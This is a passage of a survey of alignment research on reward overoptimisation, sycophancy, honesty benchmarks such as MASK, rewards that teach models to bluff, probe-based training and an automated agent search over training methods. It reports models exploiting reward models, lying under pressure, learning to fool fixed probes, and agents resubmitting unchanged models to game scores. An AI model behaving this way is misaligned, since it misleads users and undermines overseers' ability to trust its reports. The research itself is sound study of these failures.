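gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL that the developer allows and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, allowing the model to move further brings no benefit, and with a small K, neither do extra comparisons.

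They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. The best gain rose roughly with the square root of log M. With noise-free labels, a curve of that form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. When they added noise that changed a third of the labels, the curve fit slightly less well but the trend remained, which supports the idea that more data averages out random error.

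Adding comparisons brings small returns at this scale. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 11%, and increasing it to 3 million would raise it by another 9%. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so their curve combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied ones.

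Training directly on comparisons doesn't avoid the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

In all of these experiments, whatever the gold model or GPT-4 prefers counts as the truth. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In the flattery example, the gold model would prefer the wrong answer, and so would a perfect copy of it.

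### Returns to volume in larger training runs

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) separately varied the parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using GLM models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from both human preferences and answers marked right or wrong, and most of their tests were of reasoning.

Hou and colleagues found that a reward model got better at choosing among answers on a mathematics task when they added either new questions or more solutions to the same questions to its training data. For the same total amount of data, new questions helped more.

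More prompts for reinforcement learning helped much less. With over 200,000 prompts available, the language model improved quickly on most reasoning tests, then levelled off, although its reward continued to rise. Having the model write four answers to each prompt instead of one brought most of the available gain, and with 16 answers, performance on a chat test fell sharply. Larger language models also benefited less from the whole process. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning fell from 4.4% for the smallest language model to 1.9% for the largest.

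Changing the learning algorithm made almost no difference in experiments by Hou and colleagues. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model and four answers per prompt, PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, averaged 53.5 and 53.6 on five tests. Enlarging the reward model from 9 to 32 billion parameters raised PPO's average from 52.3 to 53.5, but PPO did better on the chat test with the smaller reward model. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preferences.

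Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result on a larger scale at ByteDance, in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then fell. For about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the reference answer. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the references and used phrasing that exploited the reward model.

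Adding only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores to the original set raised the larger model from 34.0 to 35.1 on the harder of the test sets. Increasing the share to 20% or 50% lowered the smaller model's performance. The larger shares also included prompts with higher scores, which are easier to exploit, so the decline comes from which prompts were added as well as how many.

The type of reward affected how long training kept improving scores. Scores on tasks with automatic checkers rose throughout. On tasks graded by a reward model, scores rose until about step 2,800 if the model could compare the answer with a known solution, and until about step 2,100 if it could not. Shen and colleagues therefore moved mathematics and coding to the start of training, before the weaker rewards had stopped being useful.

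### What very large preference collections improved

Two other projects from 2025 give more support to collecting more comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. The effect of volume depended on what they tested:

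- Detecting answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that missed the question, improved steadily with more data at every model size.
- Recognising correct answers in mathematics, coding and similar fields improved on every test only in the largest model. The smallest did not improve at all, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder tests.
- Predicting which answer people or GPT-4 would like better soon stopped improving, and in some cases got worse.

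Style is part of the explanation, because the models at first relied too heavily on answer length. Early in training, one model agreed with voters on 82% of the pairs in which they preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data, its accuracy rose slowly on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and held steady on the others. Length still predicted the models' choices better than it predicted the voters' own, but the difference shrank with more data and larger models. More data therefore reduced the models' excess reliance on length, but it could not correct any preference for length in the votes themselves.

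The source of the votes also mattered. Models trained on 800,000 pairs from a single site scored 76.7 on one general benchmark with StackExchange data, 66.1 with Quora data and 59.5 with Reddit data. Training on forum data first also improved the results of later training on other preference data, most of all where that other data was scarce. When Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 expert comparisons, starting from the forum-trained version raised its accuracy on mathematics from 69.9% to 77.2%. With about 800,000 comparisons from another collection, the increase was from 79.4% to 83.0%.

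Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. Their best reward model trained only on these pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73.8 for the strongest earlier open model, which has 70 billion.

The gain depended on checking the pairs. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding more checked pairs kept improving the results. About 290,000 of the checked pairs, or 1.8% of that version's data, were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues also found a use for discarded pairs whose labels seemed reversed. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers and added these pairs to the 26 million, which raised the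 average from 85.8 to 88.6.

Liu and colleagues also tested what made human checking effective, starting from a model that scored 71.0. Checks by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators had guidance on what a good answer to each prompt required, and to 3.2 points when they also followed a detailed protocol and could use search engines and other tools. Checking by language models without human examples added 0.1 points. The comparison controlled for differences between the sets of pairs, so it is fairly direct evidence that the quality of a judgement depends on what the judge can look up. It also suggests that giving annotators search tools could help with the hard misconceptions, on which crowd workers without internet access were least reliable.

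These benchmarks test for accuracy, safety and resistance to superficial style, but none measures sycophancy separately. So they can't show whether a reward model with a much higher score is less likely to favour answers that agree with the user.

### Separating the truth from the user's opinion

Another remedy is to change the examples used to train the model. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied Google's PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters. Sycophancy increased with model size and instruction tuning, neither of which involves ratings. The models could recognise false addition statements when asked neutrally, but agreed with them if the user did.

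Wei and colleagues generated training examples from public language tasks that already had correct labels, adding user opinions that the model should learn to ignore. This works because the label doesn't depend on the user's opinion. If half of the users are right and half are wrong, the opinion carries no information about the answer, and a model that follows it will often be wrong. Ordinary preference data is seldom balanced this way, because most users who state a fact are right. After a short round of training on the new examples, the PaLM models were less sycophantic.

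Later evidence for the method is limited. Wang (2024), in *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures*, reported higher accuracy and less sycophancy from a similar approach, but tested it on only 100 true-or-false questions. Chen and colleagues' AI agents, whose targets included sycophancy, also worked with small sets of examples, though the number needed may depend on the size of the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a related correction for preference data. They would check how often raters reward agreement with valid and invalid claims, then reweight the data before training, but they have not yet trained a model on the reweighted data.

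Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 current models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, 3,298 prompts designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. High rates are therefore avoidable, at least on this test, but the comparison cannot show which training choices account for the differences. Adding a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, without any further training.

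Wei and colleagues' method is also hard to apply to many of the prompts. A true-or-false task comes with a label, so it is easy to generate a prompt in which the user is wrong. When a user asks whether they treated a friend fairly or whether their business plan is sound, there is usually no label, and someone first has to judge how much agreement the user deserves.

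## Honesty: model scale, scoring rules and direct training

The PaLM models that agreed with users' incorrect sums had the knowledge to reject them, so they were dishonest and not just mistaken. Training larger models on more text has made their beliefs more accurate, but there is much less evidence that it makes their statements match those beliefs.

### When larger models were less truthful

For a time, scale did not seem to improve even accuracy. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA*, covering areas such as health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most other language tasks.

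Lin and colleagues expected this result if models were learning false answers from their training text. A model trained to predict what people write is rewarded for reproducing their misconceptions, and a larger model reproduces them more faithfully. The training objective therefore set the floor of the learning curve, the error that scale alone can't remove. They suggested that fine-tuning on objectives other than imitating web text would help more than scale.

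Ren and colleagues, who built the MASK benchmark, note that this trend later reversed, with TruthfulQA scores rising as models grew larger still. One possible reason is that the web also contains corrections of most popular misconceptions, and more capable models can learn to repeat those instead. But they argue that higher scores on such a test are weak evidence of honesty. The scores show that a model's beliefs are more often true, but a model with more accurate beliefs can be just as likely to make false statements when given a reason to.

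### Comparing statements with beliefs

MASK measures the two separately. It has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that developers cannot train on them. Each example contains a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test asks the model about it neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A prompt written by a person then gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. A second language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them. If B is the belief, S the statement under pressure and T the truth, then

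the model is accurate if B = T, and it lies if S ≠ B.

The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers on topics where the model has no consistent belief.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

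The negative correlation may partly come from the scoring. Larger models give consistent answers to the neutral questions more often, so they have more opportunities to lie. If two models each lie about half of the things they have beliefs about, a smaller model with beliefs on 50% of the examples scores 75%, while a larger one with beliefs on 90% scores 55%. The 27 models were also trained differently after pretraining. The result is therefore good evidence that scale alone has not made models honest, but weak evidence that scale makes them less honest.

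Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a normalised honesty score, which leaves out examples where the model has no clear belief. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 87%, Llama 4 Maverick 50%, Qwen3-Coder 48%, and Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, 45%. Size cannot explain gpt-oss-120b's lead, because Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, four times as many. The most likely cause is something in OpenAI's training, but Meta's comparison cannot show what. The score also counts refusals as honest, so part of the lead may come from gpt-oss-120b refusing more often.

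Meta raised its own model's score from 45% to 57% without training by instructing it, in the system prompt, to state what it knew and discuss any conflict with its instructions before answering. Meta had noticed that when the model's reasoning did not mention such a conflict, the answer was usually dishonest. Without this prompt, the model scored 55% when the judge could see its reasoning as well as its answer, because the reasoning often contained the truth that the answer left out.

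### Lying or playing a part

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, 2025) questions whether tests like MASK identify deception. It gives an example from MASK in which the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all the documents were safe, in a reply full of stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. Under MASK's rules this is a lie, because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the model may have been writing fiction that it did not expect anyone to believe.

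Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect various system prompts in real use. Three of the four rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have prompted this suspicion, so the answers do not show that it is present when the model responds to MASK.

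A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Comparing its claim to be Qwen with its answer in another conversation would make a sincere mistake look like a lie. This seems to be less of a problem for MASK's prompts, since Gemini almost always dropped its assigned role when told to stop role-playing.

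The automatic labels contain ordinary errors too. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86% of the time. In another check, they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the labels in 84% of the clear cases. This shows that the model could usually identify its own false statements, but not that it meant to deceive, since an actor could do the same after a play. A MASK score is best read as a measure of how readily a model states falsehoods when a prompt calls for them, not of a tendency to deceive people for its own ends. That readiness still matters to anyone who might read the resulting press statement.

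### Why guessing pays

MASK also excludes cases where a model has no consistent belief, which include many invented facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. Under MASK's rules none of these answers would be a lie, yet each misrepresents how much the model knows.

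Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Anyone with a language model can use it to judge statements, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. If the model rarely wrote false statements, it would also be good at this judging task. They prove that, approximately,

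rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate in judging,

where half of the statements to be judged are valid and half are errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, judging a proposed date is no better than tossing a coin. The error rate in judging is then close to one half, and a date that the model writes is almost certain to be wrong.

A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. More text helps when it repeats facts that were rare before, but it also adds new people, many of them mentioned only once, so the share of rare facts need not fall much as the corpus grows.

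A model could avoid these errors by saying it does not know, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

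Their solution is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to say "I don't know" and score zero. Under ordinary grading, it could expect 0.6 points from the same guess. The better choice changes although the model and its knowledge stay the same.

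The calculation shows which answer earns the most points, but it does not show that benchmarks cause current models to guess or that a model trained on the new rule would learn to follow it well.

### When training rewards a bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how training responds to rewards of this kind. Suppose that a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input that makes the program fail, and a test can confirm this. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because passing some tests does not rule out other failures. Let the reward be b for answering "correct" and r for a "buggy" answer with a working example, and let p be the share of the model's examples that work. On a buggy program, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. They predicted that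 honesty would survive training if

pr/b > 1.

The prediction follows from the training algorithm, a version of GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt. When a group contains both bluffs and honest attempts, the type with the higher average reward becomes more likely. One of the models had p = 0.77, so r had to be more than about 1.3 times b.

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles, in which a 3-billion-parameter model judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. Bottman and Oblomkov could check both verdicts exactly, but they gave a reward of b for an unproved "yes" so that it would work like the answer "correct". Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started above the threshold ended in a collapse of honesty.

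Below the threshold, some runs recovered because the model got better at honest attempts during training, which raised p. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery, which gave honest verdicts a reward of r at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average rose as the model improved. The table shows how many runs ended with the honest verdict on at least 60% of the puzzles where a bluff was possible.

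| Puzzles | Starting value of pr/b | Honest with the checker | Honest with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter proofs | 0.93 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Shorter proofs | 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Shorter proofs | 1.07 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Longer proofs | 0.92 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the checked runs that started at 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. Under the lottery, bluffs displaced honest attempts. The results differed because the reward depended on the attempt being right only in the checked runs.

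Even above the threshold, honesty can fall at first. "Correct" is the right answer for programs without bugs, and learning to give it there also makes the model more likely to give it for buggy ones. With this pull included, honesty rises at a given step only if

pr/b > 1 + κ,

where κ is the relative strength of the pull, and p now gives more weight to items on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull fades as the model settles on the right answer for programs without bugs. On the shorter puzzles, runs that started a little above the threshold fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. On code, honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended, so a developer who stopped early could have mistaken a temporary dip for a failure.

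Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily causes the opposite problem, and the model starts to call correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would happen in the two code models above a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the models still labelled 79% and 78% of correct programs as correct, about as many as before training. At 3, they labelled only 45% and 52% as correct. Over-refusal spreads in a similar way.

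The models that collapsed could still tell the puzzles apart. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect whether a puzzle's conclusion followed. After the collapse, the same probe still ranked a puzzle whose conclusion followed above one whose conclusion did not in 92% to 99% of pairs. Training had changed the models' answers far more than their internal representations, so this was a failure of honesty as well as accuracy.

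Another experiment tested a penalty like the one that Kalai and colleagues propose. A model solving school mathematics problems earned 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The threshold becomes

λ = p/(1 − p),

which has the same form as t/(1 − t). The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so penalties above about 2.3 should favour "I don't know". With a penalty of about 9, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%, both runs ended with the model claiming ignorance on nearly everything, including problems it could have solved. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. A scoring rule that works well in a test can therefore be a poor training reward, because a model may learn to decline in general before it learns which questions it should decline.

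One remedy is to start with a generous reward for honest attempts and reduce it once the model has improved. On the longer proofs, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded the model only for verdicts backed by valid evidence. They then switched to the reward in the last row of the table, and the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. Models trained on that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and none recovered above 47%.

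These experiments were small, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters trained for at most 200 steps on narrow tasks. Many of the results rest on one run, and the code experiments place the threshold only between 0.95 and 2. The experiments still show clearly that the reward can determine whether a model reports the information it has, even when the problems stay the same.

### Acting on what the model represents

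If a model represents the truth without stating it, developers may be able to work on the representation directly. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, did this without changing the model's weights. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake at work and a user asked about it, and collected an honest and a dishonest answer to each. A classifier then found the direction v that best separated the activations of the two kinds of answer. As the model writes, the method measures how far each activation h lies along this direction, a distance ρ. If ρ is below the classifier's boundary m, the activation becomes

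h′ = h + (s − ρ)v,

where s is a value typical of honest answers. Activations already on the honest side stay as they are.

This raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 54% to 81%. It also lowered the model's scores on general tests, because the activations for many ordinary prompts lay near or below the boundary. A gentler version, which moves activations further the more dishonest they look, reached 76% and preserved more of the model's abilities.

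Herbster and colleagues also tried steering in a game in which impostors have to lie to the other players, the crewmates. When they steered only the impostors, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95%. Since lying is part of the game, the method may partly work by making the model less willing to play a deceptive character. That would also raise MASK scores, for the reason Smith and colleagues give. The effect of the 50 scenarios about admitting mistakes carried over to very different situations, but it is unclear whether only honesty carried over.

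Steering is also less reliable on smaller models. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Steering at a single layer lowered the honesty of two Qwen models by about 2.5 points each. Spreading the change over many layers, with most of it in the middle, improved all seven models and raised Llama 3.1 8B from 21% to 38%. Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK but reported scores for all of it, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

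Other researchers have made the change permanent through training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes as the only alignment signal, rather than as lie detectors for people who label data. Training pushes the activations of Qwen3-14B towards what the probes classify as honest, while a second loss term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to its original ones. On 100 MASK prompts, honesty rose from 47% to 63% with a single probe and to 75% with a group of probes, with no loss of general ability. The researchers also used MASK scores to choose which version of the model to analyse, so the gain might be smaller on new prompts.

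The method depends on updating the probes as the model changes. In matching experiments on harmful requests, models trained against fixed probes learned to satisfy the probes while still giving harmful answers. Updating the probes greatly reduced the harm. The researchers refitted them on the same labelled examples each time, so the improvement did not come from more labels. The amount of data did matter in a comparison with DPO on harmful requests, where probe training balanced safety and ability better when examples were scarce and DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs.

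Some critics oppose training against probes because a model might learn to hide its dishonesty from them, leaving developers with no way to detect it. In this study, new probes fitted after training still detected dishonesty almost perfectly. But they were tested on the same kind of examples as before, and it is unclear whether new probes would still work after much stronger training.

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) describes a method in which the model, after its normal answer, writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge rewards this confession only for its honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting that it took a shortcut. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour.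 On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in only 4.4% of cases.

Confessions expose misbehaviour but do not prevent it, and they work only when the model can detect what it has done. For example, a model can confess to bluffing about a program that it represents as buggy. But when a model gives a wrong birthday, it may have no information that the date is wrong, and rewarding honest confessions cannot supply the correct one.

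## Experiments that change the data and the objective separately

Many of the improvements described so far came from changing the examples and the training objective together. OpenAI's confession training, for example, added a new kind of answer, a new reward and a judge to apply it. The combined gain doesn't show how much each change contributed. A few experiments come closer to making one change at a time.

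### What a clean comparison holds fixed

To isolate the effect of the objective, a researcher has to train two copies of the same model with different objectives, using the same examples and number of updates, and then give both the same tests. Isolating the effect of the data requires changing the examples while keeping the objective fixed. Unequal tuning can also skew a comparison of methods, because researchers often tune a new method more carefully than an old one.

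Two clean comparisons may still not settle the question, because the value of new data can depend on the objective. Suppose that a model scores 50 with the old data and the old objective, 51 with only the data changed, 52 with only the objective changed, and 70 with both changed. A developer who changes the data first would credit the data with 1 point and the objective with 19. One who changes the objective first would credit the objective with 2 points and the data with 18. Most of the gain,

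70 − 51 − 52 + 50 = 17 points,

belongs to the combination, and only an experiment that runs all four versions can measure it.

In preference optimisation, even the definitions overlap. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × margin)

for each pair of answers, where σ turns any number into a probability. The margin is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that the data affect DPO only through these margins, and that mislabelled pairs push the model towards worse answers. A developer could remove those pairs, which is curation, or change the loss to give them no weight, which changes the objective. The trained model would be the same.

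The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment by Ivison and colleagues that varied the data and the objective separately. Better preference data improved results by 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, improved them by 2.5%. These figures depend on the alternatives tested, since a worse starting dataset would have made data look more important. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) kept the objective fixed at DPO and found that the quality of the preferred answers mattered most, while the quality of the rejected answers mattered much less.

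### A search through 1,601 training methods

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues described a much larger set of comparisons, produced by automated researchers at Anthropic. The study covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, and used an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for each. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

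For each attempt, an agent wrote a description of its method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received the scores but never the test questions. The agents could not write the training answers themselves or take them from a larger model. They proposed 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 for cheating, mostly because the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

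The score is the share of safety headroom closed, meaning how much of the distance to a perfect result the training covered:

headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its headroom. Each failure had three to five tests, because methods tuned to a single test often fail on others. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 81% of the headroom on one test and 1% on another gives 9%, while an ordinary average would give 41%. If the model fails to improve on even one test, its score is zero.

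The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved scores on a test that the agents had not known about. But in all ten cases, the reported methods lowered scores on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, by up to 12 points. These methods passed the study's check on general abilities because it rejected a method only if its losses were too large to be due to chance.

### Restricting the search on sycophancy

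To find out whether the data or the objective mattered more, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with some options removed. All four searches used the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B. The table's last two columns give the headroom closed on two of the three tests. One measures whether the model changes its feedback on a piece of work to suit the user, and the other whether it sides with users who were in the wrong in a personal conflict.

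| What the agents could use | Best overall score | Feedback on work | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of public data, unaltered | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation of any data they could build | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| No restriction on the method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Self-distillation trains a model to match a frozen copy of itself. In the version aimed at sycophancy, the copy sees a question without the user's opinion and the model in training sees it with the opinion. For each token of the answer, training reduces

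KL(model's probabilities with the opinion ‖ copy's probabilities without it).

Suppose the copy gives "no" a probability of 90% when someone asks neutrally whether a claim is true, but the model gives it only 30% when the user believes the claim. Training moves the 30% towards the 90%. This term sets a target for every next token, including those that begin an agreement, while imitation would only raise the probability of one written answer. The agents could also apply the term to ordinary prompts, where it keeps the model close to its original behaviour and protects its abilities. The experiment doesn't show which use helped more.

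Adding this one term closed about two thirds of the gap between imitation with free data and the unrestricted search. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to activation steering. The winning method in the unrestricted search first pushed the frozen copy's activations away from a sycophantic direction, then trained the model to match the steered copy. That last step is hard to classify as a change to the data or to the objective, because the steered copy supplies better targets, much as better data would. None of the four searches tested plain imitation of a steered copy's answers.

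The results give some support to the claim that the objective mattered more than the data, but they cover one failure and one small model, with one search per condition. The searches also don't show the best result possible in each condition. Agents with free choice of data could have used the public datasets unaltered, so their lower score must come from luck or a less effective search. When Chen and colleagues separately removed parts of the agents' working environment, results varied more between repeats of the same condition than between conditions. The gap between 18.7% and 26.4% could therefore be due to chance. The larger gap between the two imitation searches and the other two is more convincing.

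The geometric mean also makes the differences look larger. The table's figures imply that the best methods closed roughly 2% to 4% of the headroom on the third test in the two imitation searches and about 8% in the other two. Ordinary averages over the three tests would be about 15%, 13%, 28% and 36% for the four searches. The order is the same, but the unrestricted search's result is 2.4 times that of imitating public data, compared with 4.4 times under the geometric mean. Chen and colleagues did not check these four best methods on the held-out test.

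### When imitation was enough

In a strong counterexample from the same study, the best method against deception used only imitation, on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and closed 82% of the headroom for Gemma-2-2B. Its training set included pairs of prompts that asked the model to continue from a planted statement and differed only in whether that statement was true. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything. The model wrote the training answers itself, except for a few fixed words that introduced each correction.

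The design of these examples separated the truth from the pressure to say something else, as self-distillation did for sycophancy. It probably helped that the examples used facts with known answers, such as capitals and chemical symbols. Many personal conflicts have no known answer, and imitation barely improved results on the sycophancy test that used them.

Training set size had little relation to how well a method scored. Chen and colleagues extracted the size from the descriptions of 1,449 methods and compared it with the scores for each of ten failures. For seven of the failures, the rank correlation was between −0.12 and 0.11. The clearest exception was power seeking, where the average set had 286 examples in the lowest-scoring tenth of methods and 530 in the highest. Hallucination had a similar correlation, but the averages differed little, at 2,730 and 2,845 examples.

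This evidence is observational. Methods with larger datasets also differed in their objectives, filters and settings, so the evidence doesn't show the effect of adding data to a fixed method. The range of dataset sizes was also narrow, with typical sets of about 300 to 2,800 examples, depending on the failure.

### Changing only the data for a stronger model

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues gives more direct evidence for data. They gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and let the agent change only the training data. The agent tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and training on it brought the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

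The scores come from Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and then grades the conversation. The audit covered all ten failures at once. Chen and colleagues rejected a dataset if it made any of the ten failures significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to notice it was being tested.

The checkpoint had already been through initial supervised training that included alignment-relevant data, though not most of Anthropic's later alignment training. The 2,400 examples therefore built on that training, and the result doesn't show that so few would be enough for a raw pretrained model. The much larger published pipelines, such as those for Tülu 3 and Llama 2, also trained different models for much broader purposes.

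Chen and colleagues also let the agent change only the data, not the objective, to keep each attempt cheap and fast. The experiment shows that well-chosen data can achieve a lot with a capable, partly trained model, but a new objective might have closed the remaining seven-point gap or done as well with fewer examples.

The limit on refusals matters when comparing such scores. In a week-long search on GLM-4-32B, an open model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 on a similar measure, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best method they accepted scored 21.6.

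### Imitation data against preference optimisation

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared much larger public datasets, some with millions of examples. They tested versions of Llama 3 8B that they or others had fine-tuned on these datasets. Their benchmark, first called MisMo-Bench and later SOS-Bench, combines existing benchmarks into scores for world knowledge, instruction-following and safety. Its 152,380 items have known answers, so it can be scored without using a language model to choose the better response.

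The size of the imitation set predicted all three scores better than its curation method did, and the effect was largest for instruction-following. Variety also helped in some cases. On coding tests, fine-tuning on a mixed collection of 4 million examples gave a score of 18.6%, compared with 5.3% for 2.8 million programming examples. But on mathematics, the same mixed collection gave 10.7%, compared with 13.0% for a specialist set of 860,000 mathematics examples.

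Feuer and colleagues then trained three of the fine-tuned models with DPO, a preference optimisation method, on about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The table gives the change in each score, in points. The last column is the result on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers.

| Imitation set | Examples | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Language-model judge |
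|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 330,000 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | 200,000 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The changes in instruction-following are all smaller than the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Magpie has the clearest gain in safety. The safety change for UltraChat is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere lists the score after DPO as 46.8 instead of 48.5, which would make the change −1.1. Four other preference methods, tested on the UltraChat model, did not improve all three scores either.

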